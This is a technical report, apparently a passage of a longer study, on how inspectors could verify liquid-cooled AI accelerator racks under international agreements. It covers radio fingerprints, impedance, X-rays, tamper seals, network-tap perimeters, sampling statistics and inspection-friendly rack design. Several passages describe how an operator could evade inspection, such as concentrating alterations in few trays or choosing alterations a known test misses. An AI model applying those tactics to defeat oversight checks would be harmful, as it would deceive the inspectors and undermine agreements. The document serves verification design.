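The test room was a 6 m steel shipping container holding empty steel drums. Over four weeks, the fingerprint stayed stable enough for the inspector to notice when a drum moved by about 1 mm. Moving a drum by 7.5 mm changed the signal as much as removing it. The alarm threshold was three standard deviations above the average error in an undisturbed room. If the errors followed a bell curve, a single measurement would exceed the threshold by chance about once in 740 times. One query a minute would then produce about two false alarms a day, so an inspector would want to see several failures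 in a row before acting.

The operator might also learn to predict the answers. Tobisch and colleagues trained neural networks on up to 1.28 million measurements and could not fool the inspector with 16 or more mirrors in use. They extrapolate that defeating 20 mirrors would take about 11 million measurements, or roughly eight weeks of continuous measuring, and that defeating 16 would take two weeks. An inspectorate that visited twice a year would therefore need more than 20 mirrors, which the design allows.

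Tobisch and colleagues name data centers as a possible use, but in a working hall, unlike a sealed container, technicians walk in and out and move cables. Each change would spoil the inspector's secret list. A locked store of spare trays, or of crated racks waiting for installation, would suit the method much better. Even there, the fingerprint would show only that nobody had disturbed the crates since the parties sealed the room. Replicas like those in the Supermicro allegations would pass every query if they were already in the crates at that point.

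### Electrical impedance

The chips on a circuit board draw their current through a shared network of copper layers and capacitors. How this network's impedance, meaning its opposition to alternating current, varies with frequency depends on everything connected to it. Adding or swapping a part changes the impedance even if the part is switched off. *ChipletQuake* (2025) points out that checks of a system's behavior, by contrast, do not find dormant additions.

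An inspector can measure impedance by sending a signal into the network and recording how much of it comes back. The reflected fraction is

Γ = (*Z* − *Z*₀)/(*Z* + *Z*₀)

where *Z* is the impedance of the network and *Z*₀ is that of the instrument, usually 50 ohms. Safa, Mosavirik and Tajik (2023), in *Counterfeit Chip Detection using Scattering Parameter Analysis*, use reflections to detect counterfeit and recycled chips that are already soldered to a board, since their impedance differs from that of genuine ones. *PDNPulse* (2022), which also looks for anomalies in a board's power network, cites two related methods. ScatterVerif verifies whole boards from their reflections, and ImpedanceVerif puts the sensor on the chip. According to Shaygan Tabar and colleagues, Mosavirik and colleagues detected added resistors, and even polishing of the chip's package, by analyzing the power network of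 an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the user can reconfigure.

Boards for powerful processors normally have a very low impedance, which makes the reflection hard to read. If *Z* rises by a tenth, from 0.10 to 0.11 ohms, Γ changes only from −0.9960 to −0.9956. The inspector needs either a precise instrument or separate connections for sending the signal and measuring the voltage.

The layout of a rack is a bigger obstacle. While a tray is in its slot, an instrument on the bus bar would measure it together with the power shelves and all the other trays. After withdrawing the tray, the inspector could touch a probe to its power contacts without opening or draining it. But the tray's internal converters, which lower the voltage for the chips, largely separate the chips from the contacts, so the probe would reveal little about the accelerators.

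A sensor on the chip would avoid this problem. *ChipletQuake* describes one for packages in which several pieces of silicon share a base layer and a power network. Large accelerators are built this way, so such a sensor might detect a substituted part without anyone lifting the cold plate. A user can load a sensor onto an FPGA as part of its configuration, but an accelerator's circuits are fixed at the factory, so NVIDIA would have to design the sensor in. That raises the same question of trust as attestation.

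Reflections may be more useful for the copper backplane, which an inspector would otherwise have to dismantle the rack to examine. A pulse sent down a pair of wires partly reflects wherever the impedance changes, such as at a spliced-in tap, and the echo's delay gives the distance to that point. Signals travel about 20 cm per nanosecond in cable, so an echo from 50 cm away returns after a 5-nanosecond round trip. With one compute tray removed, the inspector could reach 288 of the 5,184 pairs. The other ends of those pairs would still be connected to the switch trays, so NVIDIA would first have to confirm that the pulses are harmless to the switch chips. Connectors also cause echoes, so the inspector would need readings from an untouched cartridge to know which echoes are normal.

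### X-rays

*Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, recommends X-rays for finding departures from the official design. Laboratories already compare images of suspect electronic parts with images of a known-good part, following the industry standard SAE AS6171. Software can align the two images and mark the differences.

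Whether this works on a compute tray depends on how much radiation gets through the cold plates. The fraction that passes through a layer is

*I*/*I*₀ = exp(−(*μ*/*ρ*) · *ρ* · *x*)

where *x* is the thickness, *ρ* is the density and *μ*/*ρ* is the mass attenuation coefficient, which measures how strongly a gram of the material blocks X-rays of a given energy. Hubbell and Seltzer (1996), in *X-Ray Mass Attenuation Coefficients*, tabulate it for the elements from hydrogen to uranium. For copper, it is about 0.458 cm²/g at 100 keV and 0.156 cm²/g at 200 keV (keV, or kiloelectronvolt, is a unit of X-ray energy). The density of copper is 8.96 g/cm³ according to the Particle Data Group's *Atomic and nuclear properties of copper (Cu)*. For 1 cm of copper at 100 keV, the exponent is 0.458 × 8.96 × 1 = 4.10, and 1.6% of the X-rays get through. At 200 keV the exponent is 1.40, and 25% get through.

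The tray's steel lid and floor also take a share. The table treats each as 1 mm of pure iron.

| Material in the beam | Passes at 100 keV | Passes at 200 keV |
|---|---|---|
| 1 cm of copper | 1.6% | 25% |
| Lid and floor alone | 56% | 79% |
| 1 cm of copper, lid and floor | 0.9% | 20% |
| 2 cm of copper, lid and floor | 0.015% | 5% |

At 200 keV, enough radiation passes through to form an image, but a small part is harder to see because it darkens the image only slightly. A bare piece of silicon 0.7 mm thick blocks about 2% of 200 keV X-rays. The detector needs about 60,000 photons per pixel to distinguish that difference from random noise with a comfortable margin. With 20% getting through, the source has to send about 300,000 per pixel, and at 100 keV it would have to send ten times as many. A packaged chip also contains copper and solder, which make it easier to see. But the cold plate's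 channels, the board's copper layers and hundreds of solder joints all overlap in one image, so the inspector would want views from several angles.

The coolant also shows up, because a layer 1.5 mm deep blocks about 2% of the beam, the same as the piece of silicon. An inspector who compared a full tray with a drained one would see differences along every channel, and an air bubble could look like a missing part. The two trays should therefore be either both full or both drained.

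A tray has to leave its slot to be X-rayed. A beam aimed down through a full rack would have to cross the cold plates of many trays. Ten plates with 1 cm of copper each would pass about one photon in a million at 200 keV, before counting any steel. Industrial scanners with far higher energies could penetrate more metal, but the image would show all the trays on top of one another, and people nearby would need heavy shielding. A withdrawn tray can stay closed and full of coolant, but someone has to carry it to a shielded machine.

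Operators will also ask whether X-rays damage memory. Flash memory stores data as trapped electric charge, which radiation can release. The technician can remove the drives before the scan, but not the small flash chips that hold firmware on the boards. The accelerators' memory loses its contents whenever the power goes off, so only permanent damage would matter there.

Hubbell and Seltzer also give energy-absorption coefficients, which an inspector can use to estimate the dose. For 300,000 photons per pixel and pixels 0.1 mm wide, the dose to silicon is about 3 milligray, less than a patient typically receives in a CT scan. Real detectors miss some photons, which raises the dose needed, and a three-dimensional scan with a thousand images could take it to several gray. Before proposing the procedure to an operator, an inspectorate should try all of it on a spare tray and then test the tray's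 memory.

Nuclear inspectors rely mostly on looking, counting, measuring with tape and tipping cans to test their weight, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). They rarely use X-ray scanners, though they also have weight sensors for detecting dummy items. Weighing a tray on the lift would cost almost nothing. A scale could easily detect a missing 200-gram card, but losing 200 milliliters of coolant would reduce the weight by almost the same amount.

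### Getting a trusted reference

Engineers call a known-good unit a golden sample. If the operator supplies the golden sample, it may itself be altered, and every tray with the same alteration would then pass inspection. A sample from the manufacturer helps only if the inspector trusts the manufacturer.

Researchers who study nuclear disarmament face the same problem with warheads, since no inspector may look inside one. In *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (2017), inspectors arrive unannounced at a missile site and pick a warhead at random from a deployed missile. Both sides guard it jointly, and it becomes the template for all later comparisons. A warhead chosen this way is probably real, because a country is unlikely to put fakes on its own missiles.

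Inspectors could pick a compute tray from a running rack in the same way. They would be fairly sure of getting a working tray, but if the operator had put the same hidden adapter in all 900 trays, the template would contain it too. To address this, inspectors could X-ray the chosen tray and measure its impedance, then take it apart completely. If the teardown finds nothing wrong, the measurements become the reference in place of the dismantled tray. Inspectors should repeat this with several trays, because unmodified trays differ slightly and manufacturers change their suppliers.

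Each tray needs its own reference radio fingerprint, taken just after someone has opened and checked the tray. Another tray's fingerprint won't do, because a cable lying a few millimeters to one side may change it. Comparing later readings with the reference shows whether anything in the tray has changed since it was checked.

*Parasitic Circus* (2024) examines whether impedance checks can work without a golden sample. For example, an inspector could calculate the expected impedance from the board's design files. The manufacturer would have to share those files, and the calculation would have to account for small electrical imperfections in every component.

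The two sides also have to agree on what counts as a match. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) describes a protocol in which a treaty fixes the statistical test, its threshold and the measuring time in advance. Both parties then watch as the template and then the candidate are measured under the same conditions. If inspectors of AI racks did the same, neither they nor the operator could dispute or change the threshold after seeing the result. The warhead protocol also puts an "encrypting foil" in the beam for both measurements to protect design secrets. X-rays of an accelerator might expose NVIDIA's secrets too, so the company may insist that inspectors see only the differences between two images.

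### What a working rack would do to the readings

The next table shows how ordinary data center conditions might affect each method. The radio entry on temperature comes from the ten-day server test, and the other entries are inferences or calculations.

| Condition | Radio fingerprint | Impedance | X-ray comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving coolant | No effect inside metal plates; bubbles or movement in plastic hoses might resemble tampering | Little direct effect | None, because the tray is out of the rack; bubbles may show |
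| Vibration | Moves cables and adds noise | Disturbs the probe's contact | None if the tray is clamped |
| Changing temperature | Usable when processor temperature varied by over 20 °C; a wider range is untested | 10 °C of warming adds about 4% to the resistance of copper | 20 °C of warming stretches 30 cm of copper by 0.1 mm |
| Dense metal | Hides whatever is under or behind it | Little effect | Darkens the image and hides small parts |
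| Normal repairs | Require a new reference | Change the reading if a part on the board changes | Show up as differences to check against the repair log |

Temperature and vibration are engineering problems whose effects an inspectorate could measure on a real rack in a few weeks. If the manufacturer took the reference at the factory, the radio test would also have to include shipping, because Staat and colleagues did not test the humidity, shocks and wide temperature swings that occur in transit.

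Repairs complicate these tests because replacing a network card makes the same kind of change as adding a device. The operator could also use a genuine repair to hide an alteration. The safest rule is to treat a repaired tray as unverified until an inspector has opened it and taken a new reference. In a hall where technicians service trays every week, many trays could be waiting for an inspector at any time.

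### Seals and coatings

Tamper-evident seals and coatings, like the seals that nuclear inspectors put on containers, need no power and send no signals. If the operator cannot copy a seal or remove it cleanly, an intact seal is evidence that nobody has opened the joint it covers since the inspector applied it. It is not evidence that the tray was free of hidden devices when it was sealed.

The inspector therefore has to open and check a tray before sealing it. To make the seal harder to copy, MIRI suggests clear epoxy resin filled with reflective particles. The particles settle in a random pattern, which the inspector photographs and checks against the photo on the next visit. MIRI proposes this for the inspectors' own monitoring devices, but a drop of the same resin could go over a joint on a tray.

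On a GB300 tray, an inspector could use seals in several places:

- A seal from the front of the tray to the rack frame would show whether anyone had withdrawn the tray. The inspector can read it from the aisle.
- A seal across the seam of the lid, or over one of its four screws, would show whether anyone had opened it. The inspector may have to slide the tray forward to see this.
- Resin over the fasteners of a cold plate would show whether anyone had lifted the plate, but only to somebody who has the lid off.
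- Seals on the housings of the cable cartridges would have to go on before the technicians fill the rack with trays.

Nothing should go on the faces of the coolant or data connectors, because a flake of resin there could disable the tray. Coating a whole board could trap heat in air-cooled parts and would make repairs almost impossible. The adhesive also has to survive years of warmth.

A seal on the lid does not cover the other ways into a tray. Someone could change a drive or plug a device into a network port without touching the lid, so the drive bays and unused ports need their own seals. Broken seals will be common because technicians have to break them for every repair. The operator should record the reason for each break and photograph the seal before and after the repair, and the inspector should compare the photographs with the record. If each photograph takes a minute, an inspector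 could check the front seals on all 900 compute trays in a hall in 15 hours, with every tray still running.

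## What verification proposals ask for, and how many trays must be opened

Seals, X-rays and radio fingerprints are worth using only if an inspector needs to know what is inside a tray. Researchers who design verification for AI agreements disagree about how often that is necessary. Some propose counting chips and leaving cameras on site. Others would monitor the cables that leave a group of racks and mostly ignore the chips, and one study also proposes taking apart a random sample of machines. The choice matters a lot to operators because each tray an inspector opens takes four accelerators out of service.

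### Counting chips and leaving cameras behind

Scher and Thiergart ask for little access to the hardware. Countries would declare their data centers and keep a registry of the AI chips in them. Inspectors would pick a random sample of registered chips and use their unique identifiers to confirm that they are there. Between visits, cameras would watch the chips, and both sides would monitor everything that passes through the gates, an arrangement with a precedent in the START nuclear arms treaty. The main attraction is speed, because Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could begin counting in less than a year, while chips that securely report their location are at least two years away.

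As proposed, none of this involves opening a tray. In a GB200 rack, however, the cold plates hide any printed identifiers, so the inspector would have to rely on attestation. Scher and Thiergart call basic serial numbers "not adversarially robust" and consider it unclear how well current chips protect the keys used for attestation. They also expect checks for tampering to be easy only if the chips are already tamper-evident.

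Cameras may work better for these racks than for older ones. Nobody can reach an accelerator without sliding out its tray, so a camera in the aisle doesn't need a view of the chips. If it records every tray withdrawal, the inspector can compare the recording with the repair log. Like a seal, though, a camera is no help unless an inspector has checked the trays first.

### Adding verification hardware

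Counting chips cannot show what they are doing. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report by Harack, Trager and colleagues from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposes ways to check this. Its schemes rely on cryptographic commitments, short strings that a computer calculates from a piece of data. A commitment reveals nothing about the data, but the operator can use it later to prove that the data has not changed. The two sides would jointly build a neutral data center, whose computers would examine the operator's real data and report only whether the work followed the rules.

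The commitments could come from the protected mode that some accelerators already have, or from new devices in the network. Harack and colleagues are wary of adding new verification features to accelerators. Chips with those features would take years to spread, and nobody can fully verify a finished leading-edge chip without destroying it. Simple network devices don't need leading-edge manufacturing, so both sides could watch them being made in an older factory. Harack and colleagues think these devices might take only several months of focused work to design, build and deploy.

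The schemes still depend on physical inspection. Harack and colleagues presume that both sides have inspected all the hardware involved and then monitor it continuously. For a liquid-cooled rack, inspection could mean anything from tracing cables to lifting every cold plate, and the burden on the operator would vary enormously. Harack and colleagues also list techniques for inspecting data center hardware as needed research, so an inspectorate could not yet assume it would be able to carry out such inspections. They judge that states could not verify rules about data center computing today, but could after five years of serious effort.

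### Watching the links

Another way to avoid inspecting the chips is perimeter monitoring, in which the inspector watches everything that enters or leaves a group of racks. The bandwidth limit that Scher and Thiergart favor is a simple version. In their example, several groups of 128 accelerators jointly train Llama 3.1 405B, a language model with 405 billion parameters. Each group has to send and receive about 812 gigabytes every 6.2 seconds, or 131 gigabytes a second in each direction. A group that only answers text queries needs about 85 kilobytes a second, roughly 1.5 million times less.

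The limit has to fall in that gap. Scher and Thiergart assume that better methods could cut the training traffic 10,000-fold, to 13.1 megabytes a second, and they want to slow even that training about a hundredfold, which gives a limit of roughly 125 kilobytes a second. Loading the model at that rate would take 75 days, so they would allow a fast connection for large transfers, perhaps once every 48 hours. They offer these figures only as an illustration. Training methods may improve further, and models that produce images or video may need more bandwidth than the limit allows.

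Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper, wants to know what passes through the links as well as how much. The main tool is a network tap, a device that copies the traffic on a cable. The procedure has four steps:

1. Taps on the links between a group of racks and the outside world compute hashes of the traffic. Only the hashes go to the inspector.
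2. The operator stores the traffic itself, or keeps enough information to reproduce it.
3. The inspector later picks some hashes at random, and the operator feeds the matching traffic into an isolated set of computers inside its own data center.
4. The operator, the inspector and a third party each have a trusted computer there. All three rerun the work, and a result comes out only if they agree.

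In this design, inspectors confirm that the devices are wired and installed correctly, but do not need to examine the chips in depth. Cankaya doubts that such an examination could ever satisfy a rival state. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer could sabotage a chip in ways that even an electron microscope would hardly reveal. Arms control specialists spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, but succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Cankaya therefore treats any chip the other side made as untrusted, even after inspection.

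Guards, cameras and sensors would continuously watch the outer perimeter, the cabling of the taps, who enters the data center and which devices they touch. Inspectors would check a random sample of the seals, the sensors and the optical parts that direct the traffic. The optical parts can be as simple as a splitter made of two fused glass fibers, which an inspector can examine under a microscope.

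Cankaya published the paper as a draft to attract corrections and describes its section on threats as under-developed. How to install the taps securely and power them is still an open question. The design also assumes that a group of racks can communicate with the outside only through the tapped links.

The agreement among these proposals is weaker evidence than it appears, because some people worked on more than one of the documents. Cankaya also wrote MIRI's May 2026 study, which examines whether an operator could get around the taps. One of the two people who wrote the chip-counting proposal also works at MIRI and contributed to the Oxford report.

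### What the perimeter leaves to check

If nothing bypasses the monitored links, most reasons to inspect a chip no longer apply. An accelerator might be counterfeit, altered or more powerful than declared, but its results still have to pass through a tap before anyone outside can use them. If the operator's account of the work is false, rerunning a sample of it should reveal the mismatch without the inspector having to lift a cold plate.

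Export-control officers mainly want to locate the chips, so they would gain less unless someone also watched the gates and checked what left against the registry.

Showing that nothing bypasses the links is harder. Harack and colleagues list proving a negative among the main challenges of AI verification, and this is a good example. A single undeclared connection would disprove the operator's claim, so to confirm it, an inspector would have to check not just the taps but everywhere such a connection could be, including inside the trays.

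Perimeter monitoring reduces the need to open trays but does not remove it. It also makes the search easier, because the inspector looks for a part that should not be there rather than checking whether an accelerator is genuine. That usually means taking off the lid but not the cold plates, although something could still be hidden under a cold plate.

The search is easier still if a small leak is tolerable. MIRI's study sets the tolerance at a few thousand bits per second. At 5,000 bits per second, copying a model with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, would take more than three years. Enclosures, filters and sensors around the racks would limit how much data a hidden device could send out, and inspectors could concentrate on devices powerful enough to exceed the tolerance. The study concludes that this favors the inspector in a guarded facility. That conclusion rests on a three-week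 research sprint, and the study's author expects governments to build a prototype and try to defeat it before they trust such a design.

Where to draw the perimeter depends on the rule being verified. MIRI's example puts one perimeter around eight racks, which is cheaper than enclosing each rack separately. Eight GB200 racks hold 576 accelerators, which could all communicate with one another unobserved. That might be acceptable for a rule about which models an operator offers to the public, but not for a rule that limits groups to 128 accelerators. Verifying that limit would require a perimeter around each rack of 72.

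### How many trays to withdraw

An inspector who has to look inside trays will rarely be able to look inside all of them. MIRI and Cankaya both use the same rule to decide how many are enough. Suppose a fraction *p* of the trays is altered. A tray picked at random is unaltered with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent picks are all unaltered with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of picking at least one altered tray is therefore

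*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If 1% of trays have been altered, an inspectorate that picks 299 at random has a 95% chance of including at least one altered tray. If 0.1% have been altered, it needs to pick about 3,000 for the same chance. These numbers are about the same for a facility with 10,000 trays as for one with a million.

The formula assumes that each tray goes back into the pool and could be picked again. A real inspector would not withdraw the same tray twice, so a single facility requires slightly fewer withdrawals. In a hall of 100 racks with 1,800 compute trays, 18 of them altered, the first pick misses the altered trays with probability 1,782/1,800, the second with probability 1,781/1,799, and so on. The product of these fractions falls to 5% after 275 withdrawals, compared with 299 under the formula.

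The check itself may also fail. If it recognizes an altered tray with probability *s*, and the hall has *N* trays of which *D* are altered, then any one altered tray escapes with probability 1 − *s* × *n*/*N*. The chance of catching at least one is close to

*P* = 1 − (1 − *s* × *n*/*N*)^*D*

The table applies this to the hall of 1,800 compute trays.

| Altered trays | Withdrawals for a 95% chance if the check never fails | Withdrawals if it recognizes half |
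|---|---|---|
| 180 | 29 | 58 |
| 18 | 275 | about 550 |
| 5 | about 810 | about 1,620 |
| 1 | 1,710 | Impossible in one round |

An operator can therefore make inspection much harder by taking the same number of accelerators from fewer trays. Suppose it wants to sell 72 of its 7,200 accelerators. If it takes one from each of 72 trays, an inspector who can recognize the gap needs to withdraw only 72 trays for a 95% chance of finding an altered one. If it takes all four from each of 18 trays, the inspector needs to withdraw 275.

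The number of trays a cheat has to alter depends on the purpose. Selling accelerators is worthwhile only in quantity, so it would involve many trays. An undeclared connection through the perimeter is more worrying, because one tray might provide it for a whole group of racks, and sampling is unlikely to find a single altered tray. Lowering the capacity of any hidden connection would also help, since an operator would presumably have to alter more trays to move the same amount of data.

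A clean result from 275 withdrawals means that if 18 or more compute trays had been altered, the inspector would probably have found one. It does not mean there is a 95% chance that the hall has no altered trays. The result also doesn't cover the 900 switch trays. To be as likely to detect alterations to 1% of those, the inspector would need about 254 more withdrawals, almost as many as for the compute trays, even though there are half as many switch trays.

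Withdrawing 275 trays would be very disruptive for the operator. A random sample of that size would include trays from about 95 of the 100 racks. If each withdrawal took an hour, one team would need 34 eight-hour days, or about seven working weeks. The operator could restore altered trays overnight before the inspector reached them, so somebody would have to guard or seal the rest of the hall throughout that period. Even if only one withdrawal in 1,000 damaged a connector or caused a leak, the chance of at least one accident would be 24%.

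A smaller sample can still deter cheating. An inspector who withdraws 29 trays has a 25% chance of picking at least one of 18 altered trays. That is enough to discourage an operator that would lose, if caught, more than four times what it stood to gain.

Perimeter monitoring has an advantage because it lets the inspector sample records instead of trays. Cankaya considers sampling useful once an inspectorate can carry out hundreds or thousands of checks per audit, which is far more realistic when each check is a computation. One system that Cankaya cites can prove that a 13-billion-parameter model processed a text correctly without revealing the model's parameters. Each proof takes 803 seconds on one A100 accelerator, so 300 proofs would occupy that accelerator for 67 hours, whereas withdrawing 300 trays would interrupt 1,200 accelerators. The inspector still needs to open some trays, because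 any gap in the perimeter would leave the records incomplete.

### Weak checks on many trays

For 18 altered trays, the formula depends on *s* and *n* only through their product. A check that recognizes half of the altered trays is as good on 550 trays as a perfect check is on 275. The less sensitive check is the better choice if it costs less than half as much per tray.

The difference is greatest when the weak check doesn't require removing trays. Suppose an inspector can test every tray in its slot, but the test detects only one altered tray in five. Testing all 1,800 trays this way gives a 98% chance of catching at least one of the 18 altered trays, compared with 64% for a perfect examination of 100 trays.

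False alarms reduce this advantage. At the 2.4% rate from the desktop radio experiment, the inspector would have to open 43 unaltered trays as well as the few altered ones, still far fewer than 275. Frequent false alarms can also give a cheating operator an excuse. Cankaya warns that an operator may dismiss a real finding as a malfunction, and that an inspectorate that treats every fault as a violation will soon wreck the agreement. The parties would need to agree beforehand on how to investigate a suspicious tray until they can tell whether a fault or cheating caused the result.

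If only one tray has been altered, inspecting every tray does not make up for a weak test. An inspector who examines all 1,800 trays with a test that recognizes half of alterations has a 50% chance of finding the altered one. Five full rounds of inspection would raise this to 97%, but only if the test's misses are independent from one round to the next.

Often it won't be. "Recognizes half" might mean that the test catches any alteration about half the time, or that it always catches some kinds and never catches others. In the second case, an operator who knows the test can choose an alteration it never catches, and checking every tray ten times would not find it. The operator has time to find such a gap because, as Cankaya points out, an attacker can practice on a replica of the inspection equipment.

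An inspectorate should therefore combine a quick check of many trays with a thorough examination of a few, chosen at random from all the trays, not just those that failed the quick check. Ten thorough examinations would have a 9.6% chance of including at least one of 18 altered trays. If the alterations stayed in place through ten such visits, the chance would rise to 63%. The operator also could not rehearse for an examination whose methods it did not know. MIRI similarly argues that when inspectors take hardware to their own laboratory, a cheat can only guess what they might miss.

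### What a teardown costs

In MIRI's study, inspectors could check most groups of racks from the outside and open some servers to look for undeclared ordinary parts, such as extra storage drives. They would reserve destructive teardowns for additions hidden inside a normal-looking component.

The study leaves open whether a teardown favors the inspector or the cheat, offering only an intuition that a capable agency with unlimited time would make cheating considerably riskier. This uncertainty also affects the sample size, because a laboratory that recognizes only half of the buried alterations has to destroy twice as many trays for the same confidence.

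The study assumes a price of $4 million per rack, so each inspection of ten racks would disassemble or destroy about $40 million of hardware ("tens of millions of dollars" in the study's words). That is a tenth of the equipment in the hall of 100 racks.

Sampling whole racks is also risky. Ten random racks have an 88% chance of including at least one of the 18 altered trays if each is in a different rack, but only a 10% chance if the operator puts them all in the same rack. Picking 180 compute trays, the number in ten racks, at random from the whole hall would give an 85% chance wherever the operator had put the altered ones, but the inspector would disturb most of the racks in the hall instead of ten.

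Sampling single trays also allows smaller teardowns. Even if the compute trays made up the rack's whole price, each would cost about $220,000, so destroying ten would cost at most about $2.2 million. MIRI suggests cutting the cost further by destroying only selected components, since some of the most likely hiding places are cheap to replace.

By comparison, the study estimates that parts for the enclosures, filters and monitoring equipment would cost $35,000 to $150,000 for every eight racks. For 100 racks, that is $0.4 million to $1.9 million, less than the price of one rack. The estimate excludes guards and inspectors, and its author found it hard to establish what the power filters would cost in mass production. Still, the gap is wide enough that an inspectorate would probably spend first on the perimeter and limit teardowns to a few trays per visit.

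If the operator of the 100-rack hall followed Lenovo's advice to keep 2% spares, it would have 36 spare compute trays to replace those that inspectors took away. If inspectors took ten on each visit, the spares would run out on the fourth.

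## Whether racks should be designed to be inspected

Withdrawals and teardowns cost so much partly because manufacturers designed these racks for repair technicians without considering inspectors. Manufacturers could design future racks for inspection too. The nuclear industry has tried this approach, called safeguards by design, in which a plant's builder plans for the inspectors' work from the first drawings.

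### How nuclear inspectors check a design

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert civil nuclear material to weapons, and its inspectors need to know the layout of each plant they check. *Final Report of the Third International Meeting on Next Generation Safeguards* (Lockwood, Peranteau and colleagues, 2011) describes the procedure. The state must send the IAEA design information as soon as someone decides to build the plant or authorizes construction, and at least 180 days before construction begins. Inspectors then compare the plant with the documents, and keep doing so until it has closed for good. This is called design information verification. At a uranium enrichment plant, they check that the pipes run where the state said they would, that the stations where uranium enters and leaves work as declared, and that nobody has made an undeclared change.

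Engineers have settled most of the design by 180 days before construction, so safeguards by design has to begin earlier. It is also voluntary. Poirier, Whitlock and colleagues point out in *Supporting Nuclear Growth Through Safeguards by Design* that the legal duty to supply design information falls on the state, not on designers or vendors.

Inspectors' requests to builders are often simple. Lockwood and colleagues report that specialists at the 2010 meeting suggested labeling the pipes, avoiding complicated pipe runs and keeping sightlines clear. Whitlock's *Safeguards by Design* gives the example of a store for spent nuclear fuel, whose designers should consider where the IAEA will put its seals so that later inspections disturb the operator as little as possible.

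One documented case of early planning is MELOX, a French factory that makes reactor fuel from uranium and plutonium. Michael McMahon of the nuclear company AREVA told the 2010 meeting that Euratom, the European inspectorate, had been involved during the factory's construction. Its inspectors got to know the production process, and the safeguards used equipment and production data that the operator already had. McMahon said Euratom met all its objectives without reducing the factory's output or endangering its workers.

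This is the company's account of its own project, and the published summary has no figures for what the early start saved. Participants at the meeting seem to have noticed this gap, because they recommended looking for specific examples of early planning saving time or money. They also observed that nobody had applied the idea broadly or systematically. Whitlock (2024) lists less retrofitting among the main benefits, but adds that early planning can take significant state resources. The nuclear record therefore supports early planning as sensible practice but does not show how much it saves.

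### Where the comparison fails

Inspection features are harder to pay for in AI racks than in nuclear plants because the racks have shorter lives. A nuclear plant may operate for decades, while O'Gara and colleagues assume that an accelerator stays in use for about three years. Suppose a feature adds $4,000 to the price of a $4 million rack. With two inspections a year, the rack would be inspected six times in its life, so the feature would have to save about $670 per inspection to pay for itself. In a plant inspected just as often for 40 years, the same feature would have to save only $50 per inspection.

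Inspectors can also weigh nuclear material and measure its radiation. Accelerators have no equivalent property, since an accelerator weighs the same whether it is training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions.

The 180-day rule would not help much either. Engineers finish a rack's design well before most of the data centers that will use it exist, and the manufacturer is often in a different country. By the time the host state sent in its design information, nobody could change the rack.

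Racks have two advantages over nuclear plants. A manufacturer builds the same model thousands of times, so inspectors could study the model once and then compare individual racks with it. New features also spread quickly. If operators replace a third of their racks each year, a feature built into every new rack will be in all of them within three years, without retrofitting.

### Seven features an inspector would want

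The table lists seven features, most of them parts of the rack itself. Features marked "inference" follow from the service procedures and measurements described earlier, and no one appears to have published a proposal for them.

| Feature | Check it would allow | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|
| Identity marks readable with the tray in its slot | Comparing the accelerators declared for a tray with those that answer from it | Accelerators can already sign their identity; a printed list on the tray front is an inference |
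| Seal points on tray covers and cold-plate screws | Seeing whether anyone has opened the tray or lifted a plate | MIRI proposes tamper-evident resin for the inspectors' own devices; places for it on a tray are an inference |
| Flow and temperature sensors for each tray, owned by the inspector | Noticing one missing accelerator from the tray's heat | Operators have their own sensors; inspector-owned ones are an inference |
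| Independent management port | Requesting signed statements without using the operator's network | Management ports exist, under the operator's control; an independent one is an inference |
| Withdrawal without stopping the rack | Examining one tray while the others work | Exists for compute trays in Lenovo's GB300 rack; NVIDIA claims it for switch trays in Vera Rubin |
| Reference X-ray images of each model | Finding added or substituted parts in a closed tray | MIRI recommends comparison with the official design; a duty on manufacturers to supply images is an inference |
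| Test bench with its own coolant supply | Running a withdrawn tray in front of the inspector, cut off from every network | Inference |

A printed mark on the front of a tray is most useful when it lists the identity numbers of the tray's four accelerators. The inspector can compare that list with the numbers of the accelerators that sign when queried through that tray. If someone later lifts the cold plates, the inspector can also compare it with the markings on the chips, so a cheat would have to make all three match.

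Seal points need little more than a change to the metalwork. Small holes through a screw head and the edge of the tray would let the inspector thread a wire seal, and a shallow recess away from hot parts would hold a drop of resin. On a cold plate, sealing two screws at opposite corners should be enough, because nobody can lift the plate while those screws are in place.

Sensors are harder because they come close to the coolant. A flow meter and two thermometers for each of the 27 compute and switch trays would make 81 instruments per rack, or 8,100 in a hall of 100 racks. If each instrument needed its own opening in the pipework, and one opening in 10,000 leaked each year, the hall would have about four extra leaks every five years. The manufacturer could avoid this by building closed metal pockets for thermometers into the manifold and leaving a short length of pipe exposed for a clamp-on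 flow meter. The inspector could then fit and remove the instruments without opening the loop.

The readings also have to reach the inspector unaltered. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes fitting existing hardware with power meters that detect tampering and sign their measurements. Heat and flow sensors could work the same way.

An independent management port carries a security risk. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* warns that an attacker who takes over the management system, including the management controllers, may be able to spread across a whole cluster. A port for inspectors should therefore accept only a nonce, return only signed statements, and provide no way to give commands.

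It could also be very slow. If each of a GB200 rack's 234 signed statements takes 5 kilobytes with its certificates, the full set is about 9.4 million bits. Sending it would take 31 minutes at 5,000 bits a second, a rate within the leakage that MIRI considers tolerable, and an inspector could wait that long.

The test bench would show where the signing chip is, which attestation alone cannot do. If a tray signs a fresh nonce on the bench, inside a metal screen and with no network cable attached, the key must be in that tray. The inspector could also measure the tray's heat without interference from neighboring trays. For a tray producing 6.3 kW, the bench would have to pump only about 10 liters of coolant a minute if the coolant warms by 10 °C. NVIDIA would have to confirm that a tray can run without the rack's switch trays, and supply software for the test.

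An inspectorate could start with the bench and the X-ray images, which require no change to the rack. Seal points could come with the next revision of the metalwork. Sensor pockets need a new manifold, and a separate management port needs a new circuit board.

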